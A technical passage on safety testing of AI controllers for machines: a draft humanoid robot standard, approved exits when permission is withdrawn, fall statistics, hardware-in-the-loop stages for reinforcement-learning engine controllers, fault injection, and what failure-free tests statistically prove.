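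In September 2026, a committee was still reviewing the draft. The draft must then pass two votes, each requiring approval by at least 75% of the member bodies voting (ISO, 2026). DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1* lists a parallel project to adopt it as a European standard.

The draft covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and it leaves out robots whose speed and direction are controlled entirely by an operator. It would not have applied to the robots in the restaurant and at the performance. Part 1 covers only the robot, and a later Part 2 will cover its installation.

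General sales of the Digit 5 should start about half a year before the standard appears. Agility expects to sell it in the European Union with a CE mark, so whoever assesses it will probably have to judge the risk of falling without an agreed test. Agility is helping to write both the ISO standard and an American technical report on the same kind of robot. Its experience is useful, but it has an interest in requirements that its own design can meet.

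Researchers have not settled how to test for falls either. Prather reports in *The Future of Humanoid Standards* that a study group of the engineering organisation IEEE spent 18 months looking for gaps in existing standards and called for new test methods for stability and fall behaviour. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most concern physical safety and fewer concern standards.

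### An approved way to end every task

A robot may also have to stop when nothing is wrong with it and nobody is in danger, for instance because a manager cancels the job. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that stopping halfway through a physical action can create risks of its own. He proposes that engineers define approved exits in advance for the moment when someone withdraws the robot's permission to act. For a humanoid that moves boxes, the list might look like this:

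| When permission ends | Approved exit |
|---|---|
| Standing with empty hands | Sit down, then cut the power |
| Lifting a box off a shelf | Put it back, step away, sit down |
| Walking with a box | Finish the step, stop, set the box on the floor, sit down |
| Placing a box on a moving conveyor | Finish placing it, step back, sit down |

Gill-Lakhowal suggests testing such a plan by withdrawing permission at random moments and comparing what the robot does with the approved exit. Catching a brief vulnerable moment this way takes many trials. If a task takes 20 s and the robot is vulnerable for only 0.2 s of it, each random withdrawal has a 1% chance of hitting that moment, and testers need about 300 trials for a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. Testers should therefore also withdraw permission deliberately at the moments they consider worst.

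He also recommends recording how quickly the withdrawal reaches the actuators and who approved the exit. But the plan doesn't replace a safety function, because putting a box back may take several seconds and the robot needs a faster response if a person steps under the shelf.

### What would justify removing the barrier

The evidence required depends on how often people will be within falling distance of the robot. Suppose the goal is at most one fall onto a person per million operating hours. If someone is within falling distance 1% of the time, the robot can fall unexpectedly at most once in 10,000 hours, and 30,000 hours without a fall would show this with 95% confidence. If people work beside it and are within falling distance half the time, the limit is one fall in 500,000 hours. Showing this takes 1.5 million hours without a fall, or 500 days for 150 robots working 20 hours a day.

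Earlier Digits have run for more than 65,000 hours, which would be long enough for the easier case. But Agility's announcement reports boxes moved and does not report falls. The Digit 5 also has new legs, so its hours have to be counted from zero. A major change to the balance controller should reset the count too.

Falls during safety stops need to be measured separately, and the robot can rehearse these stops behind the barrier. If a robot stops for people 20 times an hour and someone is within falling distance in 1% of those stops, the same goal allows one fall in 200,000 stops. Proving that takes 600,000 stops without a fall, which 150 robots could complete in ten days. The rehearsals would have to include stops in mid-step, with full loads and on slippery floors, and engineers would have to record where the robot lands when it falls.

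Detection needs separate evidence, since even a perfect stop doesn't help if the robot fails to detect the person. Agility says that developers should measure how often the AI fails and why, and keep monitoring it after installation. An outside assessor should review those results and a record of every fall before a site removes its barriers. Until the evidence covers side-by-side work, a site could remove barriers only in wide aisles, where people pass at a distance and the robot has time to sit down.

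## Hardware-in-the-loop testing: what it can show before release

Counting hours without a fall requires a finished robot, so it comes late in development. Much earlier, engineers can connect parts of the control system to a simulated machine and see how they behave together. Carmakers call this X-in-the-loop testing, where X stands for whichever part is real.

### Five stages

Kampmeier, Badalian and colleagues (2026), in *Production-Ready Automated ECU Calibration using Residual Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish fully simulated tests from tests with real control hardware and tests with a whole vehicle. Two further stages are common, one with only the real program and one with a real actuator on a bench:

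| Stage | What is real | Faults it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Everything simulated | Nothing | Wrong logic, a badly chosen reward, limits broken even in the model |
| Real code | The compiled program, on an ordinary computer | Number rounding, overflow, mistakes in converting the network |
| Hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) | The control computer and its wiring, sometimes a few actuators | Timing overruns, delays, lost messages, bad responses to simulated sensor faults |
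| Test bench | The actuator and its sensors, under load | Friction, heat, slow or uneven actuator response, wear if the test runs long enough |
| Supervised operation | The whole machine, with people ready to step in | Situations that nobody thought of simulating |

Rounding errors appear as soon as the real code runs. A cheap chip may store each number in 8 bits, which gives 256 possible values. If these cover joint speeds from −200 to 200 degrees per second, they are about 1.6 degrees per second apart, and any speed below 0.8 reaches the network as zero. *Learning Quantized Continuous Controllers for Integer Hardware* (2025) reports that rounding a finished network often gives worse results than training it with the rounding included.

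Finding timing faults requires testing on the real control computer. In *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026) ran forty very small policies on a microcontroller. Each took between 10 and 259 µs to compute a command, and that time varied by less than 25 ns from one cycle to the next. The computing time of a larger network can vary by milliseconds on a computer that also runs other programs.

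Wear rarely shows up before bench testing, because a simulated bearing wears only if someone has modelled its wear. The bench training of the hydraulic controller by Maitan and colleagues and the damper measurements by Ultsch and colleagues both belong to this stage. At Yokkaichi, operators typed in the AI's commands for six months, which was supervised operation rather than bench testing.

### A production engine controller with a simulated engine

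A group at RWTH Aachen University in Germany has published one of the more complete accounts of taking a policy through these stages. Its free software, LExCI, splits training between two computers (Badalian, Koch and colleagues, 2023, *LExCI*). A program called the Master runs the learning algorithm on an ordinary PC. It sends the current network to a second program, the Minion, which loads it onto the control hardware, runs it, and returns the recorded measurements and rewards. The Master then updates the network and repeats the cycle. The control hardware only runs the network, so slow training steps cannot delay a command.

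The group first checked the software on a simulated pendulum that the policy has to swing upright. They used each of two learning algorithms to train one policy in Python, one in the engineering program Simulink and one on a dSPACE MicroAutoBox III, a control computer that carmakers use for prototypes. All six policies learned the task.

Picerno, Koch and colleagues (2023) studied the exhaust gas recirculation valve of a two-litre diesel engine in *Transfer of Reinforcement Learning-Based Controllers from Model- to Hardware-in-the-Loop*. The valve feeds some exhaust back into the cylinders, which reduces nitrogen oxide by lowering the combustion temperature. Too much exhaust makes soot and can stall the engine.

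The rig contains a production engine control unit (ECU) with a real turbocharger, throttle valves and fuel injectors. A real-time simulator models the engine, gearbox, car and driver, and generates the electrical signals the ECU would receive from sensors. The policy receives 13 inputs, such as engine speed, boost pressure and pedal position. Every 0.2 s it sets how fast the valve should open or close, up to 50% of its travel per second, so one command can move it by at most 10% of its travel. A fixed rule limits how far the valve can open while the car pulls away, and the reward penalises the policy whenever this limit changes its command.

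The policy runs on the simulator and changes the ECU's set points from there. The rig therefore tests how the real ECU and actuators respond to the policy, but not whether the ECU could run the network itself. The ECU could probably run it easily, because the network has only three layers of 16 neurons and sends five commands a second.

### The jump from simulation to the rig

Picerno and colleagues first trained policies entirely in simulation, 7.5 times faster than real time. They then moved one to the rig without further training. It produced 23% less nitrogen oxide than the production controller but 30% more soot.

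The simulated engine was the same before and after the move, so the soot must have come from the parts that changed: the production software in place of a simplified copy, the real actuators and the delays between them. A real engine would introduce further differences.

More training on the rig did not restore the balance, so the team changed the reward. They tried five penalties for nitrogen oxide, all higher than the 0.14 per gram used in simulation, and chose 0.38. This choice is surprising, because a policy that makes too much soot would seem to need a higher penalty on soot. The paper does not explain it, but the reward tuned in simulation was wrong for the hardware.

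With the new reward, they continued training four policies that had spent different amounts of time in simulation, and trained a fifth from scratch on the rig. The emissions are relative to the production controller:

| Training rounds in simulation | Hours on the rig to the best result | Nitrogen oxide | Soot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 189 | −1.2% | −0.1% |
| 25 | 205 | −2.2% | −1.5% |
| 120 | 156 | −2.5% | −5.9% |
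| 150 | 32 | −0.1% | −5.8% |
| 180 | 134 | −1.0% | −9.0% |

The paper reports that training in simulation first cuts the time needed on the rig from 189 hours to 32, a factor of 5.9. Counting the 40 hours of simulation reduces the factor to 2.6. Luck probably played a part in the 32 hours, because the policy with 180 rounds needed four times as long on the rig as the one with 150. The tests also put the production controller at some disadvantage, because the team switched off a second recirculation path that the controller normally uses.

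Picerno and colleagues point out that the simulated engine cannot age. A valve half clogged with soot after five years would respond differently, and this rig cannot test how the policy would perform with such a valve.

### A network that becomes a table

Kampmeier and colleagues, from the same group, used a production ECU with a simulated diesel engine. A small computer attached to the ECU ran a policy network that corrected the target for the air entering the cylinders. The ECU normally reads this target from a table, based on engine speed and the amount of fuel injected. After training, the team calculated the network's correction at each point of the table, added it permanently to the table and removed the network. They did this five times, starting from a deliberately poor table.

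The learned table performed about as well as the manufacturer's, with less nitrogen oxide and slightly more soot. Training covered only 431 seconds of driving, mostly at light load, and the learned table hardly changed in regions where the engine seldom ran. An engineer can see this by looking at the table and can check every entry against a limit, neither of which is possible with a neural network.

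### Training on a real engine

Bedei, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Engine Control*, worked directly with a real single-cylinder engine on a test bench, without first using a simulated one. The engine compresses its fuel until it ignites by itself, helped by hot exhaust from the previous cycle. A bad cycle therefore affects the next, and a single bad command can damage the engine. The policy sets the valve timing and the amounts of petrol and ethanol for each cycle.

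At 1,500 revolutions a minute, an engine cycle takes 80 ms, but only 13 ms are available to receive the measurements, run the policy and check its command. The work done by a cycle is normally known only at the end of the expansion stroke, which is too late. The team therefore measured the pressure until shortly after combustion and calculated the rest of the stroke, which gave them the value for the work about 14 ms earlier.

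The policy ran on a Raspberry Pi, a small general-purpose computer without guaranteed response times. It usually computed its output within 3 ms, and the team allowed 9 ms, which covered more than 99.9% of cycles. The engine runs 45,000 cycles an hour, so up to 45 outputs an hour could arrive late. The safety monitor, which runs on a separate real-time computer, is the fallback for those cycles.

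The monitor compares each of the policy's commands with limits found in an earlier series of 68,000 measured cycles, in which an algorithm moved outwards from safe settings until the pressure rose too fast or the engine misfired. If a command exceeds these limits, the monitor moves it back towards the safe starting point. In one group of similar operating states, the monitor replaced 88.5% of commands after 2,000 cycles of training and 12.9% after 27,000.

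The policy learned the task in about 50,000 cycles, or 1.1 hours of running. In a later test, it exceeded the pressure-rise limit 19 times, compared with 330 times for an earlier neural controller, though it followed the target load slightly less accurately. The monitor reduced violations on the real engine but did not prevent them all. The monitor's measurements also took longer than the training they protected.

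### Drives, trains and satellites

Electric drives need faster simulators than engines do because currents can change greatly within microseconds. *An Improved Deep Reinforcement Learning Control Strategy for Traction Dual Rectifiers* describes a 2026 test of a learned controller for the electronics that feed a train's motors. The controller runs on a real-time computer, and a programmable chip simulates the electrical circuit for speed.

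*Real-time Testing of Satellite Attitude Control With a Reaction Wheel Hardware-In-the-Loop Platform* (2025) describes tests of a controller that turns a satellite using motor-driven flywheels. Before letting the new control computer command the wheels, the team ran the same controller on it and on the simulator at the same time and compared the outputs. Both received noisy speed readings from the real wheels, so any difference had to come from the computer, the messages or the conversion of the code. The team also had to change some of the controller's gains to suit the hardware. This kind of side-by-side run would work equally well for a neural network and takes little effort.

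### Breaking things on purpose

On a HIL rig, engineers can also create faults that would be dangerous on a real machine, a method called fault injection. *A Virtual Testing Framework for Real-Time Validation of Automotive Software Systems* notes that ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, highly recommends it. For each test, engineers choose the type of fault, where it occurs and when. *Hardware-in-the-Loop-Based Real-Time Fault Injection Framework for Dynamic Behavior Analysis* (Abboush, Bamal and colleagues, 2022) presents a system that injects faults while a simulated vehicle runs. A later study using this system, *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025), changes the messages on the car's network, so the software under test stays unmodified. It compares each faulty run with a fault-free "golden run".

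A hardware-in-the-loop test can check, for example, the supervisor of the axis that slides towards its end stop at 1 m/s. This supervisor is designed for a delay of 10 ms and braking at 5 m/s², so it starts to brake 0.11 m before the stop.

- **A frozen sensor.** The position reading sticks at 0.30 m. That is a plausible value, so a check of the permitted range passes it, and the supervisor would let the axis accelerate to 1.7 m/s. A comparison with the speed sensor reveals the fault, because at 1 m/s the position has to change by 10 mm every cycle.
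- **A lost message.** The drive receives no new command and keeps following the last one. If it waits 30 ms before braking by itself, the supervisor needs 30 mm more track than its formula allows for.
- **A delayed command.** Every value is correct but old. If braking starts after 30 ms instead of 10 ms, the axis hits the end stop at 0.45 m/s. Testers can increase the delay step by step until the first limit breaks, which measures how much delay the design really tolerates.

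Faults can also occur inside the computer. The test rig for self-driving software in *FaultGene* (2026) delays sensor data, drops frames and flips single bits in the processors' registers.

A perfect score means little if the test covers too few kinds of fault. *AgriSense* (2026) tested two guards for a simulated robot that treats greenhouse plants. The check on the neural network's inputs rejected all 52 cases with missing, outdated or unsynchronised data, so it would have scored perfectly if those had been the only faults tested. But it accepted all 64 cases with infinite or extreme numbers, and one case with a timestamp in the future. A separate guard on the robot's commands rejected all 90 injected faults, including infinite and out-of-range commands.

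Longer lists of faults soon take days or months to test, because real control hardware can't run faster than real time. Eight types of fault on 20 signals make 160 faults. Testing each one at 50 moments takes 8,000 tests, or 67 hours at 30 seconds per test. Testing every pair of these faults at the same 50 moments would take more than seven months.

### What clean tests prove

Suppose a controller fails in a fraction p of all trials. The chance that N independent trials are all clean is

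(1 − p)^N

If a controller fails each independent test with probability p, it passes N tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^N. When this is below 5%, testers who see no failures can rule out that p with 95% confidence. The limit is about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes the approximation as very accurate for large N. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet had a complication with a new operation.

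The humanoid estimates in the previous section used the same rule. Applied to other tests, it gives these limits:

| Result without a failure | Failure rate that is still possible |
|---|---|
| 30 stop tests of a humanoid | 10% of stops |
| 500 simulated runs of the cautious suspension policy | 0.6% of runs |
| 1 million timed cycles of the levitation controller | 3 per million cycles, or one every 83 seconds |
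| 3 million hours of operation | One per million hours |

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) plans 20 to 30 trials for each of its scenarios, including an emergency stop while walking and a lost connection. That is enough to measure typical stopping times, but a robot that falls in one stop out of 12 would have about a 7% chance of completing 30 trials without a fall.

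A safety function at performance level d must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing takes about three million hours without a dangerous failure, which is 342 years for one machine or about three and a half years for 100 machines that never stop. If one dangerous failure occurs during the test, the required time rises to 4.7 million hours. Engineers therefore calculate the reliability of a safety function instead of trying to establish it by testing.

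The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Running the same simulated road 500 times with the same random numbers counts as one trial, and 500 trials on different smooth roads give no information about potholes. Test conditions can greatly affect the results. In Bedei and colleagues' experiments, the trained policy exceeded the pressure limit 19 times in its first test and 159 times in the test that began the next experiment. They do not say what had changed.

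### Why a small supervisor is easier to test

A supervisor that uses the braking rule has two inputs, the distance left and the speed. If each is a 12-bit number, there are 16.8 million combinations, which an ordinary computer can check in 17 seconds at one per microsecond. Adding the proposed acceleration as a third 12-bit input raises the time to 19 hours. The real control hardware runs one combination per 10 ms cycle, so even the two-input check would take nearly two days. Engineers would therefore test every combination by running the real code on an ordinary computer, and repeat only a selection on the control hardware.

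A walking policy may have 45 inputs. Testing every combination of just two values per input would take more than a year at the same speed, and would still be a very coarse test. The testers would also need to know the right answer in every case. They know it for the supervisor, because the braking rule determines whether a command is allowed, but they can usually judge the policy's commands only by seeing what the machine does next.

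A supervisor is harder to test exhaustively if it has a memory. A rate limiter is still manageable because it only adds the previous command as an input. Schenke's motor supervisor continually updates its own model of the motor, so its output depends on the last half second of measurements, and there are too many possible sequences of measurements to test them all.

### What an exhaustive test misses

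A test of all 16.8 million combinations proves that the program applies its formula correctly, but the formula may not fit the machine. If a heavier load makes the axis brake more slowly, 0.11 m is too short, but the program will still allow it every time. A HIL rig will not reveal the error if its simulated axis also brakes at 5 m/s². The official model of the H1 humanoid was wrong by more than 8 kg, and a rig built on that model would not have exposed the same error in a filter built on it.

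Good rigs simulate machines that differ from what the supervisor assumes, with weaker brakes, heavier loads and slower sensors. The simulation also has to be updated as the real machine changes. *Physics-Guided Inferencer-in-the-Loop Digital-Twin* (Zhang, Zhang and Dinavahi, 2026) notes that engineers normally have to regenerate a rig's motor model when the motor changes, and replaces that model with a neural network that can learn from new data while the rig runs. This could reduce the mismatch between the model and the motor, but test results are then comparable only if someone records which version of the model each test used.

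If nobody thought of the cable that tears when joint 5 turns too far, no test counts a torn cable as a failure, and the test report will show zero violations. Only the hazard analysis, bench testing and supervised operation are likely to reveal the missing constraint.

**Retraining after the test.** Test results for a policy apply only to the weights that were tested. Even compressing the network afterwards changes its outputs, and Cao and colleagues warn that this invalidates any statistical guarantee. Results for the supervisor remain valid if its code is unchanged and its designers assumed the policy could send the worst possible command. But a new policy may reach the supervisor's limits more often, so engineers still have to repeat the tests of the two together.

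Testing many versions of a controller raises the chance that one will pass by luck. Suppose a team tests 20 retrained versions in 500 runs each, and every version has a true failure rate of 0.6%. Each version has a 5% chance of completing its runs without a failure, so the chance that at least one does is 64%. The team should therefore retest any version that passes, with new random conditions, before releasing it.

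Retraining can also take a policy beyond the range of its safety monitor. Bedei and colleagues retrained their engine policy to get half of the engine's energy from ethanol, which took it into settings that the monitor's measurements did not cover. They therefore switched the monitor off and relied on smaller random variations and slow changes. Violations in the tests fell from 159 to 4, but nothing would have stopped a dangerous command during retraining.

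### Searching for failures

Random testing finds rare failures slowly. If one run in 100,000 breaks a limit, testers need about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A search can be much quicker. It records how close each run came to a limit, then reruns the closest ones under slightly different conditions.

Cao and colleagues use both methods. They concentrate training on the scenarios in which the current policy does worst. Once the policy handles all of them, they test it on random scenarios. If it fails in any, they add those scenarios to the training set and restart training. If it never fails, they can state a bound on the failure rate. For example, about 6,900 runs without a failure show with 99.9% confidence that the policy fails in fewer than one run in 1,000. They then widen the range of starting conditions and repeat the process. Their policies for balancing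 a pole on a cart and flying a quadrotor also worked on the real machines without further training. However, the bound covers only the simulated scenarios, with the amounts of noise the team chose.

The random test is necessary because a search chooses its runs to find failures, so it can't give a failure rate. If a search finds 40 failures in 1,000 runs, the true rate may be far below 4%. If it finds none, the 3/N rule doesn't apply, because the search may have kept exploring the wrong region. A search can also find failures that exist only because of errors in the simulator, such as a gripper passing through a table, so someone has to check whether they could happen in reality. *EAST* (2026), which injects faults into simulated robot arms with two kinds of learned policy, says that transfer to physical hardware needs separate validation because contact forces, sensing and timing can all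 differ.

Fault injection can put an upper limit on how often a fault causes failure, if testers have a reliable figure for how often the fault occurs. Suppose a sensor freezes in one run out of 10,000, and the machine stays within its limits in all of 1,000 runs with a frozen sensor. Then, with 95% confidence, at most 0.3% of runs with a frozen sensor fail, so frozen sensors cause a failure in at most three runs out of 10 million. Showing this without injecting faults would take about 10 million runs, but the result covers only that one fault.
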